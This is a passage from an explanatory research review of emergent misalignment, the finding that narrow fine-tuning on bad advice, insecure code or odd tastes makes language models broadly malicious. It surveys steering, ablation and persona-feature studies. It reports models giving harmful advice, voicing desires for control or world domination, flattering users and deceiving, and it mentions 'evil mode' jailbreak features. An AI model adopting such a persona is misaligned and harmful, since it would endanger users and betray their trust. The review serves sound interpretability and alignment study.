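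A model can therefore learn to give bad medical advice without misbehaving more broadly. To find out why ordinary training doesn't produce this narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of change to the model's middle layer: a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA.

They first measured efficiency, meaning how low a solution brings the training error for a given size of change. The size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the learned numbers. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest error on the bad medical advice, and that error was still higher than that of the general solutions.

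To measure stability, they replaced each learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result contains 80 per cent of the original change and 60 per cent of the noise. At any given noise level, the error of the narrow solution rose more than that of the general one. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became broadly misaligned again. The general solution also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that seen in pre-training.

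The general solution fits the medical data better, which is odd because nothing in those data rewards bad behaviour elsewhere. One possible reason is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text, so a few confident mistakes can greatly increase the average error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model always gives the target answer a probability of 0.5, for an average error of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.55 when it identifies the question as medical, but only 0.001 for the 3 per cent of questions it fails to identify. The narrow model does better on 97 per cent of the questions, but its average error is higher, at 0.79.

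Language models recognise most medical questions easily, which is an objection to this explanation. But some questions are borderline, such as one about a pain in the jaw, and even slight doubt about whether a question is medical raises the training loss. If the explanation is right, a narrow model should give bad advice less confidently as questions look less medical.

The same explanation would apply to a habit that has nothing to do with values. If the training examples answered medical questions in capital letters, using capitals everywhere would also remove the need to distinguish medical questions from others. Greater efficiency is therefore weak evidence of shared values. Efficiency also doesn't explain why one small change can make the model bad in general. If bad medical advice and hostility to humans had nothing in common inside the model, a single vector should not be able to produce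 both. Pre-training must have built something that they share, but it could be a value, a type of character, or merely a representation of answers that assistants don't normally give.

Varying the course of training does not seem to be enough to find the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which set the size of the training steps at each stage. They looked for runs that fitted the advice better than another run and also stayed better aligned. On their larger question sets, the biggest such advantage was only about 1.5 to 4 points out of 100. Runs that fitted the advice better were mostly worse aligned.

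### One line for many models

The amount of spread is surprisingly regular. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained five models, including Qwen, Llama and OLMo, to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They measured unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). For each pair of subjects, results from different models and training settings fell close to one line after a probit transform.

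The probit transform turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1, 98 per cent becomes 2 and 16 per cent becomes −1. This stretches the two ends of the scale, where a rate has little room left to move. If Φ⁻¹ stands for the transform, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject),

where α and β are the intercept and slope of the line.

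For spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation. The slope for this pair was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table below shows what those slopes would imply if both lines had an invented intercept of −0.5.

| Unsafe answers on the trained subject | On the other subject, slope 0.63 | On the other subject, slope 0.37 |
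|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

In this example, the flatter line means less spread only once the model has learned the unsafe behaviour well. Mukherjee and colleagues put the same condition on their claim that training later layers reduces spread.

Other settings made little difference to the slope. In the largest Qwen model, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted it by at most 0.13, while training only the last three layers lowered it by a median of 0.28. The usual ways of limiting training therefore reduce spread mainly by making the model learn less overall.

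The regularity is not equally strong across behaviours and models. When one model was left out, lines fitted to the others accounted for a median of 94 per cent of the variation in its sycophancy, but only 67 per cent for unsafe advice. For spread from sports to medicine, OLMo's slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

A shared line is not, on its own, evidence of values. These models may have learned the same value structure from similar text, but earlier researchers found the same kind of line when they compared classifiers' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, where values play no part.

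Sycophancy gives another reason to be cautious about treating breadth of spread as a measure of how central a disposition is. It appeared about as often on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers the team trained. By that measure, flattery would be more central to these models than avoiding harm. It seems likelier that sycophancy spread so widely because a model can flatter a user in almost any conversation, while unsafe advice depends more on the subject.

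### Spillover in a model with no values

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that when a model is trained on a small number of examples, some spread is unavoidable under certain conditions, whatever the model represents.

A model with two weights can show how training on one input changes the output for others. Its output is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching input number. If training has to raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent, the standard training method, adds 1 to the first weight and leaves the second alone. The output for (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6, though nobody meant to change it. The output for (0, 1) stays the same.

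Changing the weights by (1, −0.75) instead leaves the output for the second input unchanged, but this change has a length of 1.25, compared with 1 for the original change. The narrow solution is therefore larger here too, for purely geometric reasons. However, both solutions fit the training example exactly, so the toy model doesn't explain why general misalignment fits the medical data better.

For a real network, the argument uses the Jacobian J(x), a matrix that records how fast each output for the input x changes as each weight changes. If the weights move only a little, fine-tuning moves them almost entirely within a space S, which the Jacobians of the training examples define. Let K be the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the inputs that training was not meant to affect. Awasthi and colleagues call K the population tangent kernel. For a small weight change v, the quantity vᵀKv is the average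 squared change in those other outputs. The theorem requires that, for some γ above zero,

vᵀKv ≥ γ²‖v‖² for every v in S.

In other words, every weight change available to fine-tuning also moves the other outputs by some minimum amount. In the toy model, γ is 0.6 for the input (0.6, 0.8). It follows that

average squared change elsewhere ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)²,

where r₀ is the model's initial error on the training examples, σ is the largest rate at which a weight change can alter its outputs on them, and c is a constant.

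The proof also assumes that training minimises squared error and that the Jacobian changes smoothly and only slightly. Language models are normally trained with a different error measure. They are also often trained on thousands of examples, and the guarantee weakens as examples accumulate because it depends on whichever direction in S affects the other outputs least. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on very small models, the most complex with one attention layer, and say their explanation of emergent misalignment still needs detailed testing in real language models.

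Two of their experiments are nevertheless relevant to the larger models. Penalising changes to the weights made them move less, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large. Similarly, weight decay hardly altered the slopes for unsafe advice. Distance between inputs was also a poor predictor of spillover, which in one experiment grew as the test inputs moved further from the training inputs. The same happens in the toy model, where the output for (6, 8) changes ten times as much as the output for (0.6, 0.8).

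The best reply to the theorem is that it limits only the size of the change, not its content. A model that became kinder or lost its grammar would satisfy the inequality just as well as one that became malicious. Framing also matters, since training on the same insecure code causes little misalignment when the user asks for it for teaching. *Emergent Misalignment as Contextual Role Inference* argues similarly from an Anthropic experiment in which inoculation prompting stopped the spread, and concludes that something like inference produces the spread, rather than simple corruption of the weights.

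The theorem could account for that. A request for flawed code makes the model more likely to write it even before training, so the initial error r₀ is smaller and the theorem guarantees less spillover. Ruling this out would require comparing models trained with and without the classroom request whose weights had moved equally far.

Overlap and shared values can also be the same fact described at different levels. If a model used the same weights for honesty and for care about users' health, training against one would change the other, and the overlap would be large because of how the model's values were arranged. The theorem shows only that spillover can happen without such an arrangement.

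### Closeness to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues look for the explanation in the data. They collected 822 real user prompts to which a model could plausibly give a harmful answer. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After training, the closer prompts received more evil answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always received a more evil answer. Before the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07.

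The figure makes the theory look slightly stronger than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, although many layers gave similar results. Open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the three datasets of bad advice, and they leave more room for a harmful answer. This may explain part of the result, but it can't explain all of it, because the tendency did not hold for insecure code.

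They then changed the format of the training data but kept the content, for example by turning a piece of bad medical advice into a programming function that returned the same advice. These changes reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. The advice was as bad as before, so if training had simply made the model value human health less, the format should have mattered much less.

Adding a few random word fragments to the end of a test question could also move the average evilness score by more than 50 points out of 100, even though the question's meaning stayed almost intact. A direction that the team fitted to the trained models' evilness scores predicted these shifts, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, whereas distance from the training data did not.

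*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that attempts to repair misaligned models were similarly fragile. A few good examples at first seemed to realign the models almost at once, but this effect depended largely on a difference in response length. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Li and colleagues use the distance results to argue that these models have not acquired a general evil persona. When they told four ordinary models to be evil, they found no consistent link between distance and evilness, but the same models trained on insecure code showed a strong one. This is evidence against a complete switch of character, but only weak evidence against the persona selection model. Training on insecure code could make a malicious character more probable when a question resembles the training data, whereas an explicit instruction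 to be evil would make it probable for any question.

A deeper problem with treating similarity as an alternative to values is that activations represent a prompt's meaning as well as its format. Two prompts may have activations that are close together because both ask for advice, or because both involve someone who could get hurt. A correlation with distance can't show which similarity matters.

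Similarity also leaves much unexplained. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations on test prompts to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning, and explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. They found that the pattern of scores varied between harmful datasets, and note that it would be nearly the same for all of them if the original model alone determined the scores.

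### Misalignment from harmless tastes

If harmless training data can cause misalignment, harmful values in the data can't be necessary. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) noticed that misaligned models tend to express unpopular tastes in art and music, so he tested the reverse by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed such tastes. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions 15.9 per cent of the time. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock got a similar result with harmless answers that mentioned excrement. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote those answers, which rules out subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher.

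Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Position*, a call for stronger evidence in research that describes AI failures in human terms. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes and, separately, on 200 scatological examples. Of the coherent answers, 54 out of 918 (5.88 per cent) were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes and 47 out of 1,039 (4.52 per cent) after training on the scatological examples. They compare these rates with the 4.01 per cent that another team found after training on deliberately misaligned code.

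These rates are too uncertain to rank the datasets. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from the model trained on tastes, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which model judged them and whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. They also say that their results can't distinguish a change of persona from weakened safety training or lost ability. Still, given these results, a study that finds 5 per cent misalignment after harmful training has not yet shown that the harm was responsible.

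The best reply comes from Woodruff's own controls. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, caused notably less misalignment, and he found the same difference in a Qwen model. So learning to express preferences isn't enough to explain the effect. Strange datasets don't always cause misalignment either. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* found no such effect from training on "non-dual" material, a term from spiritual traditions that deny any division between self and world.

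But popular and unpopular tastes differ in more than what they suggest about character. Unpopular answers are less expected, so they probably require a larger change to the weights. The scatological data had this problem, as its training error started much higher than that of the ordinary answers used as a control. The model may also represent normal and aligned behaviour in overlapping ways, so that any push away from normal behaviour makes the model somewhat less aligned.

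Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers people had written for a question-and-answer site. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, but the lowest-rated caused more. Some of the effect therefore looks like drift from fine-tuning itself, though some depends on the quality of the answers.

### Telling shared values from overlap

Tests are most useful when the two explanations predict different answers. A reader of Woodruff's post proposed asking about things that are popular but bad for people. For instance, "follow your passion" is popular career advice, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that it often leads to disappointment and financial trouble. If training on unpopular tastes has taught a model to be unpopular, the model should keep criticising that advice, but if the training has made it harmful, it should start recommending the advice.

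The efficiency experiment needs a neutral comparison. One could train a model to use capital letters, or metric units, only in answers about medicine, and compare the efficiency of this narrow habit with that of the general one. If the gap were as large as it is for bad advice, general misalignment would be easier to learn because any conditional rule is harder to learn than a general one. A much larger gap for bad advice would suggest that pre-training had linked harmful behaviours in particular.

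An experiment could test whether distance from the training data explains the change by holding that distance constant. It would compare two groups of equally open-ended test questions, only one of which involves choices between helping and harming someone. Both groups should change by similar amounts if overlap in the data is the cause, whereas shared values should change the choices about harm more, and in a consistent direction. If shared values are the cause, that difference should also persist when the experimenter rewrites the training data in another format. Reformatting has already been found to halve misalignment, which casts doubt on shared values as the explanation for a large part of the effect.

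Insecure code is the strongest existing evidence that overlap between training prompts and ordinary questions doesn't fully explain the spread. Its prompts are much less like ordinary questions than those in the bad-advice datasets, yet models fine-tuned on it still give recognisably malicious answers.

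## Is there one internal direction behind broad misalignment?

Fine-tuning on data as different as insecure code and dangerous medical advice can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. If both kinds of training act through the same part of the network, that part should be visible in the activations. Several teams have found activation directions that make an ordinary model malicious when added and a misaligned model better behaved when removed. They disagree about how many such directions there are and whether different kinds of training share them.

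### How to find a direction and test it

The simplest method is the one Liu and colleagues used for values, subtracting one average from another:

v = (average activation over misaligned answers) − (average activation over aligned answers).

This captures every average difference between the two sets, so if the misaligned answers are also ruder or shorter, v will partly represent rudeness or brevity.

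Contrasting prompts give more control. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that takes a description of a trait such as "evil" and writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The difference between the resulting activations is the persona vector. The method works on an ordinary model, before any harmful training.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a trait first. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

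h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given word. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and work out what each one represents by reading the text that activates it most.

None of these methods shows that a direction affects behaviour. Steering can test that, and so can ablation, which removes the direction from the activations. If v has length 1, then

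steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

where α sets the strength of the push and h · v measures how far h already extends along v. If steering an ordinary model produces misalignment, the direction is sufficient to cause it. If ablation stops a misaligned model from misbehaving, the behaviour depended on the direction. A hard enough push in any direction garbles a model's output, so a good test also tries random directions and checks that the answers remain coherent.

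To compare two directions, researchers take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations from some of its pre-training text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked for features that had become more active on 44 test questions. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more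 than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and in chat data to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature's activation alone separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level.

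The team chose these ten features because they cause misalignment, so that effect is less informative than the kinds of text they respond to. The autoencoder learned its features from ordinary text, so the search could have turned up features for factual error or physical danger. Instead, many of the ten respond to a type of speaker or a tone, such as sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fan fiction, understatement and scathing reviews. One OpenAI reasoning model, after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

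However, the results don't point to a single direction. The main persona features are more similar to one another than random features are, but they are distinct and have different effects. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, whereas a satire feature did reduce it. Training on obviously wrong advice mostly activated the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated the one for understatement. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds that harmful fine-tuning increases deception fairly consistently across models, but its effects on other behaviours vary a good deal.

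Wang and colleagues also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead cut it to 0.5 per cent. After somewhat longer training, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had evidently suppressed the broad misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code, so the two are at least partly separable.

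Anthropic's researchers extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) from a Qwen model and a Llama model. Training on wrong answers to maths problems increased all three traits, although each has its own vector. Steering against the vectors after training reversed the changes but made the models less capable. *Where is the Mind?* calls persona vectors "gateway features" because changing one alters behaviour in almost every context.

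Anthropic got better results by adding the evil vector during the harmful training and leaving it out afterwards. The explanation is that training changes the weights only as much as is needed to fit the data, and less change is needed when the vector already pushes the model towards evil. By the same logic, subtracting the vector during training should make misalignment worse, and in at least one experiment it did. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during harmful fine-tuning, and its misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent, although they ran each condition only once.

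### Do different lessons push the same way?

The best-known case for a single direction is *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Soligo and colleagues took models fine-tuned on different datasets and computed a direction for each by subtracting average activations. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction could also suppress misalignment in another.

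Such comparisons rely on datasets of bad advice that all have the same advice-seeking format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* repeats the comparison with more varied data, including its datasets rewritten as code.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
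| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Format matters, since the same medical advice gives a rather different direction when it is written as code. The high cosine for unpopular tastes is also harder to explain if the direction represents "harm". Opinions such as disliking good music are harmless, but training on them moved the model in almost the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. The direction may represent something wider than harm, such as answers that assistants don't normally give, or it may partly represent the chat format.

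The same paper also tested the directions by ablation. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent. If the two directions were unrelated, removing the second should have had little effect. The second direction may have helped suppress misaligned answers in the medical model, or removing it may have disrupted the model more generally. Removing random directions of similar importance would help distinguish between these explanations.

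In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components among attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word's position to another's. They made three misaligned models by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied one head's output at a time from a misaligned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations along the misaligned model's direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three models.

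Next, they replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers gave averages of 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 per cent respectively. The three heads shared by the models were also partly interchangeable. Heads transplanted from another of the models reproduced between 59 and 119 per cent of the contribution that a model's own shared heads made to its preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones.

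These tests used only nine prompts. All three models were also fine-tuned from the same original model on advice in the same format, conditions under which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* would predict that the directions agree. Repeating the experiment with insecure code would be a much harder test.

Finding a single direction is also partly a result of the method, because subtracting two averages always gives one direction, however many features contributed to it. If three kinds of bad advice each activate features for a toxic character, a sarcastic character and a tone of understatement in similar proportions, their average directions will nearly coincide even though the model represents those features separately. The directions could therefore converge, as Soligo and colleagues argue, and still involve several features, as Wang and colleagues argue.

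### A subspace that exists before the training

A direction extracted from a misaligned model may have been created by the fine-tuning whose effects it is supposed to explain. Nadaf (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* by extracting directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model answered a question under a neutral prompt. It then processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt that attributed it to a reckless and harmful writer and once after one that attributed it to a cautious and helpful writer. Because the answer is identical, the difference in activations must come from the prompts. Nadaf collected these differences for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four directions that best summarised each set. Four directions define a subspace, which is like a plane but with four dimensions.

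The overlap between two of these subspaces is

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4,

where the θs are the angles between their best-matched directions. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and about 0.0008 for random ones. The four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the random figure.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any contrast that means the same thing in every domain will easily beat random subspaces. When Nadaf contrasted writing styles instead, such as formal and casual, the overlap was 0.801, more than 1,000 times the random figure. The overlap between the shared persona subspace and the shared style subspace is more useful. It was only 0.182, so the persona subspace is mostly not a matter of style.

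Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from the activations throughout training. None of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent without the intervention and 27.5 per cent when a random subspace with the same number of dimensions was removed instead. Adding the subspace to the original model, which had received no harmful training, raised misalignment from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent as the strength of the addition increased. At least 98 per cent of these answers were coherent, and a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any strength.

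The random control is incomplete because a random subspace carries much less of the model's normal activity than one chosen for its meaning, and Nadaf did not compare the persona subspace with another that the model uses as heavily. The persona subspace also overlaps substantially with a known direction for the assistant character, so removing it might have damaged the default persona in general. But misalignment still stayed at zero when Nadaf repeated the experiment without that overlap.

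More seriously, the intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had required in advance that this score stay within 5 points, and reports that the intervention failed the requirement. A model that can't learn the narrow behaviour can't generalise from it, so the result doesn't show that the subspace turns narrow misalignment into broad misalignment. The model may need the subspace to write as a reckless adviser on any subject, including medicine.

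The timing of the removal also matters. Removing the subspace from a model that had already learned the bad advice eliminated only 36 per cent of its misalignment, with a wide margin of error. The rest may depend on other directions. Blocking direct weight updates along the subspace during training had almost no effect (26.6 per cent against 26.7). Training can still change activations in the subspace indirectly, because a change in an early layer affects all the later ones.

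### What the first training step does

Nadaf also tested whether training data pushes a model towards broad misalignment from the very first update. The test needs a measure of misalignment that changes smoothly with the weights:

M = average of [log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)],

taken over questions unrelated to the training data. The first step of Adam, a standard training algorithm, moves every weight by about the same amount, and only the sign of each weight's gradient decides which way it moves. If the gradients of the training error for three weights were 0.2, −3 and 0.01, for example, the step would be in the direction (−1, +1, −1). The effect on misalignment is then approximately

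R = (gradient of M) · (direction of the first step),

and a positive R means that the step makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. R was higher without the teaching framing in 69 per cent of 75 question groups. The apparent intent behind the code therefore affects training from the start, as the persona selection model predicts.

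However, the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that both versions shared. Harmless chat pushed slightly harder towards misaligned answers than insecure code did, and insecure code paired with the wrong prompts pushed harder still. Most of the initial push therefore has little to do with malice and looks more like the general overlap that Awasthi and colleagues describe. The small difference between the two versions also didn't show up in behaviour. After 375 steps, models trained on the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the teaching version, the reverse of the usual result.

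Nadaf's claim that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains makes it more harmful is also fragile. The probability of misaligned answers rose more than the separate effects of the four domains would predict, but the probability of aligned answers rose too, and on the full measure M the result changed sign. When the models actually answered, 26.9 per cent of answers were misaligned with four domains, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

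The removal and injection results are much stronger, though they come from one model. They also partly answer *An Emergent Mirage*, which finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. Nadaf objects that this conclusion relies on comparing successive versions of the trained weights, without a chance baseline or any intervention.

Nadaf also finds that about 89 per cent of the code subspace lies within the one shared by all four domains, whereas *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* finds that models trained on insecure code move in a different direction from models trained on advice. These findings are compatible, because Nadaf's concerns how a model represents a reckless programmer, while the other paper's concerns how training on reckless code changes the model. Nadaf's removal experiment used bad advice, so it doesn't show whether misalignment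 from insecure code depends on the same subspace.

### Where the villain comes from

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been through post-training, so post-training might have created it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for similar directions in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in pre-training. Early versions can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave the model the start of a story that described someone called Alex as harmful or harmless. The model then continued the story with what Alex did after finding a neighbour's wallet.

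Researchers could extract an evil vector after only 0.22 per cent of pre-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could steer the finished assistant. Post-training made the evil and sycophantic vectors less effective, mainly during direct preference optimisation, but didn't replace them. This supports the view that the assistant inherits its possible characters from pre-training, although the experiment didn't include misaligned models.

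In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of text such features come from. They used sparse autoencoders to compare two fine-tuned versions of each of four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One version was trained on harmful answers and the other on good answers about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the version trained on harmful answers, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity were less active.

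About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, whereas fine-tuning had reached at most 35 per cent. Randomly chosen features that had also become more active during training almost never caused misalignment. Different features again produced different kinds of bad character. Asked the same question, Gemma 2 produced dreams of ruling the world, strict rules about gender or a call to mass action, depending on the feature used.

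They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. Documents near the top included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. Developers don't publish the data these models learned from, so the documents stand in for similar text that the models probably saw. A document can also activate a feature without having helped create it.

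To test the documents more directly, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on them. Lightly cleaned human text, paired with suitable prompts, produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and in that case 32 per cent of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, fine-tuning on these raised misalignment to as much as 10.4 per cent, with less than 10 per cent incoherence. Fine-tuning the same model on questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0 per cent misalignment. Both the villainous content and its form therefore affect the result. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one.

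They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing was crucial. In the chemistry experiment by Zhang and colleagues, answers written by people still caused broad misalignment, which suggests that the format was crucial. A bad answer to a user's question is evidence about the assistant, unlike a web page about a villain, which describes someone else.

### A character, a scale of good and bad, or a route to harmful text?

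A direction that controls misalignment might represent a type of character, a general distinction between good and bad, or simply a step that any harmful answer has to pass through. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about the last possibility. They worked with individual weights and estimated how much the model's error on harmful answers would rise if a weight W were set to zero:

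rise in error ≈ −W × (rate at which the error changes with W).

The team then deleted the weights that mattered most for complying with harmful requests, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Deleting 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all weights, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 in a model with 14 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers even when the team bypassed the model's refusals. Deleting weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so producing different kinds of harmful text seems to depend on some of the same weights. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

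Emergent misalignment doesn't appear to depend on these weights. Deleting them before fine-tuning on bad advice did not reduce the broad misalignment that followed. Deleting a different small set, which Orgad and colleagues identified from models trained on bad advice, did reduce it, and deleting weights identified with one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another. This fits the earlier behavioural finding that a model trained to comply with harmful requests produces much less unrequested harmful content than one trained on insecure code.

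After this second deletion, the models still learned to give bad advice on the subject they were trained on. In Nadaf's result, that narrow lesson disappeared along with the broad misalignment, so Orgad and colleagues have better evidence that they interfered with the spread itself. Perhaps Nadaf's subspace represents reckless advisers in general, while the deleted weights help recklessness spread from one subject to another.

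A character is harder to distinguish from a scale of good and bad, because most of these experiments vary both at once. Nadaf's prompts contrast a "reckless and harmful" writer with a "cautious and helpful" one, so the subspace could represent who is writing or how good the guidance is. Researchers could instead contrast writers who differ in character but not in goodness, such as a shy doctor and a boastful one, and separately contrast good and bad outcomes with no writer involved. They could then compare each resulting direction with the one that harmful training produces. The preference vector of Gilg and colleagues would be another natural comparison.

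The features found so far look more like characters than like a scale from good to bad. There is no obvious reason for such a scale to involve fan fiction or understatement. It also should not let a model become more criminal without becoming less accurate, but the toxic persona feature did. However, the strong resemblance between training on unpopular tastes and training on bad medical advice is easier to explain with a scale, if the scale is broad enough to cover bad taste as well as bad conduct.

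Some harmful behaviour spreads to related questions without making the model broadly misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on acceptable answers about choosing animals by sex, as farmers do when breeding livestock. The models then gave misaligned answers to 29 to 51 per cent of questions about gender equality among people, up from less than 4 per cent. On the usual questions for emergent misalignment, less than 2 per cent of their answers were misaligned. The team found a separate direction for this behaviour and others for privacy and physical safety. They traced the spread to similarities in how the original model already represented the training questions and the affected questions.

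## What keeps a learned change confined to one context or one trait?

If training can change one disposition and leave another unchanged, the two are separable, at least to that extent. Soligo and colleagues, for example, used a KL penalty to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned. A change can also be confined to a context, so that it appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. This supports a weaker conclusion, because a model that becomes malicious only when a prompt mentions fish may still show, in those conversations, all the traits that usually accompany malice.

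### The default persona and the others

Developers often put a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's message. OpenAI rewarded a model for using creature metaphors under a system prompt that described a nerdy persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they made no sense. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know why only some behaviours learned under one system prompt also appear without it.

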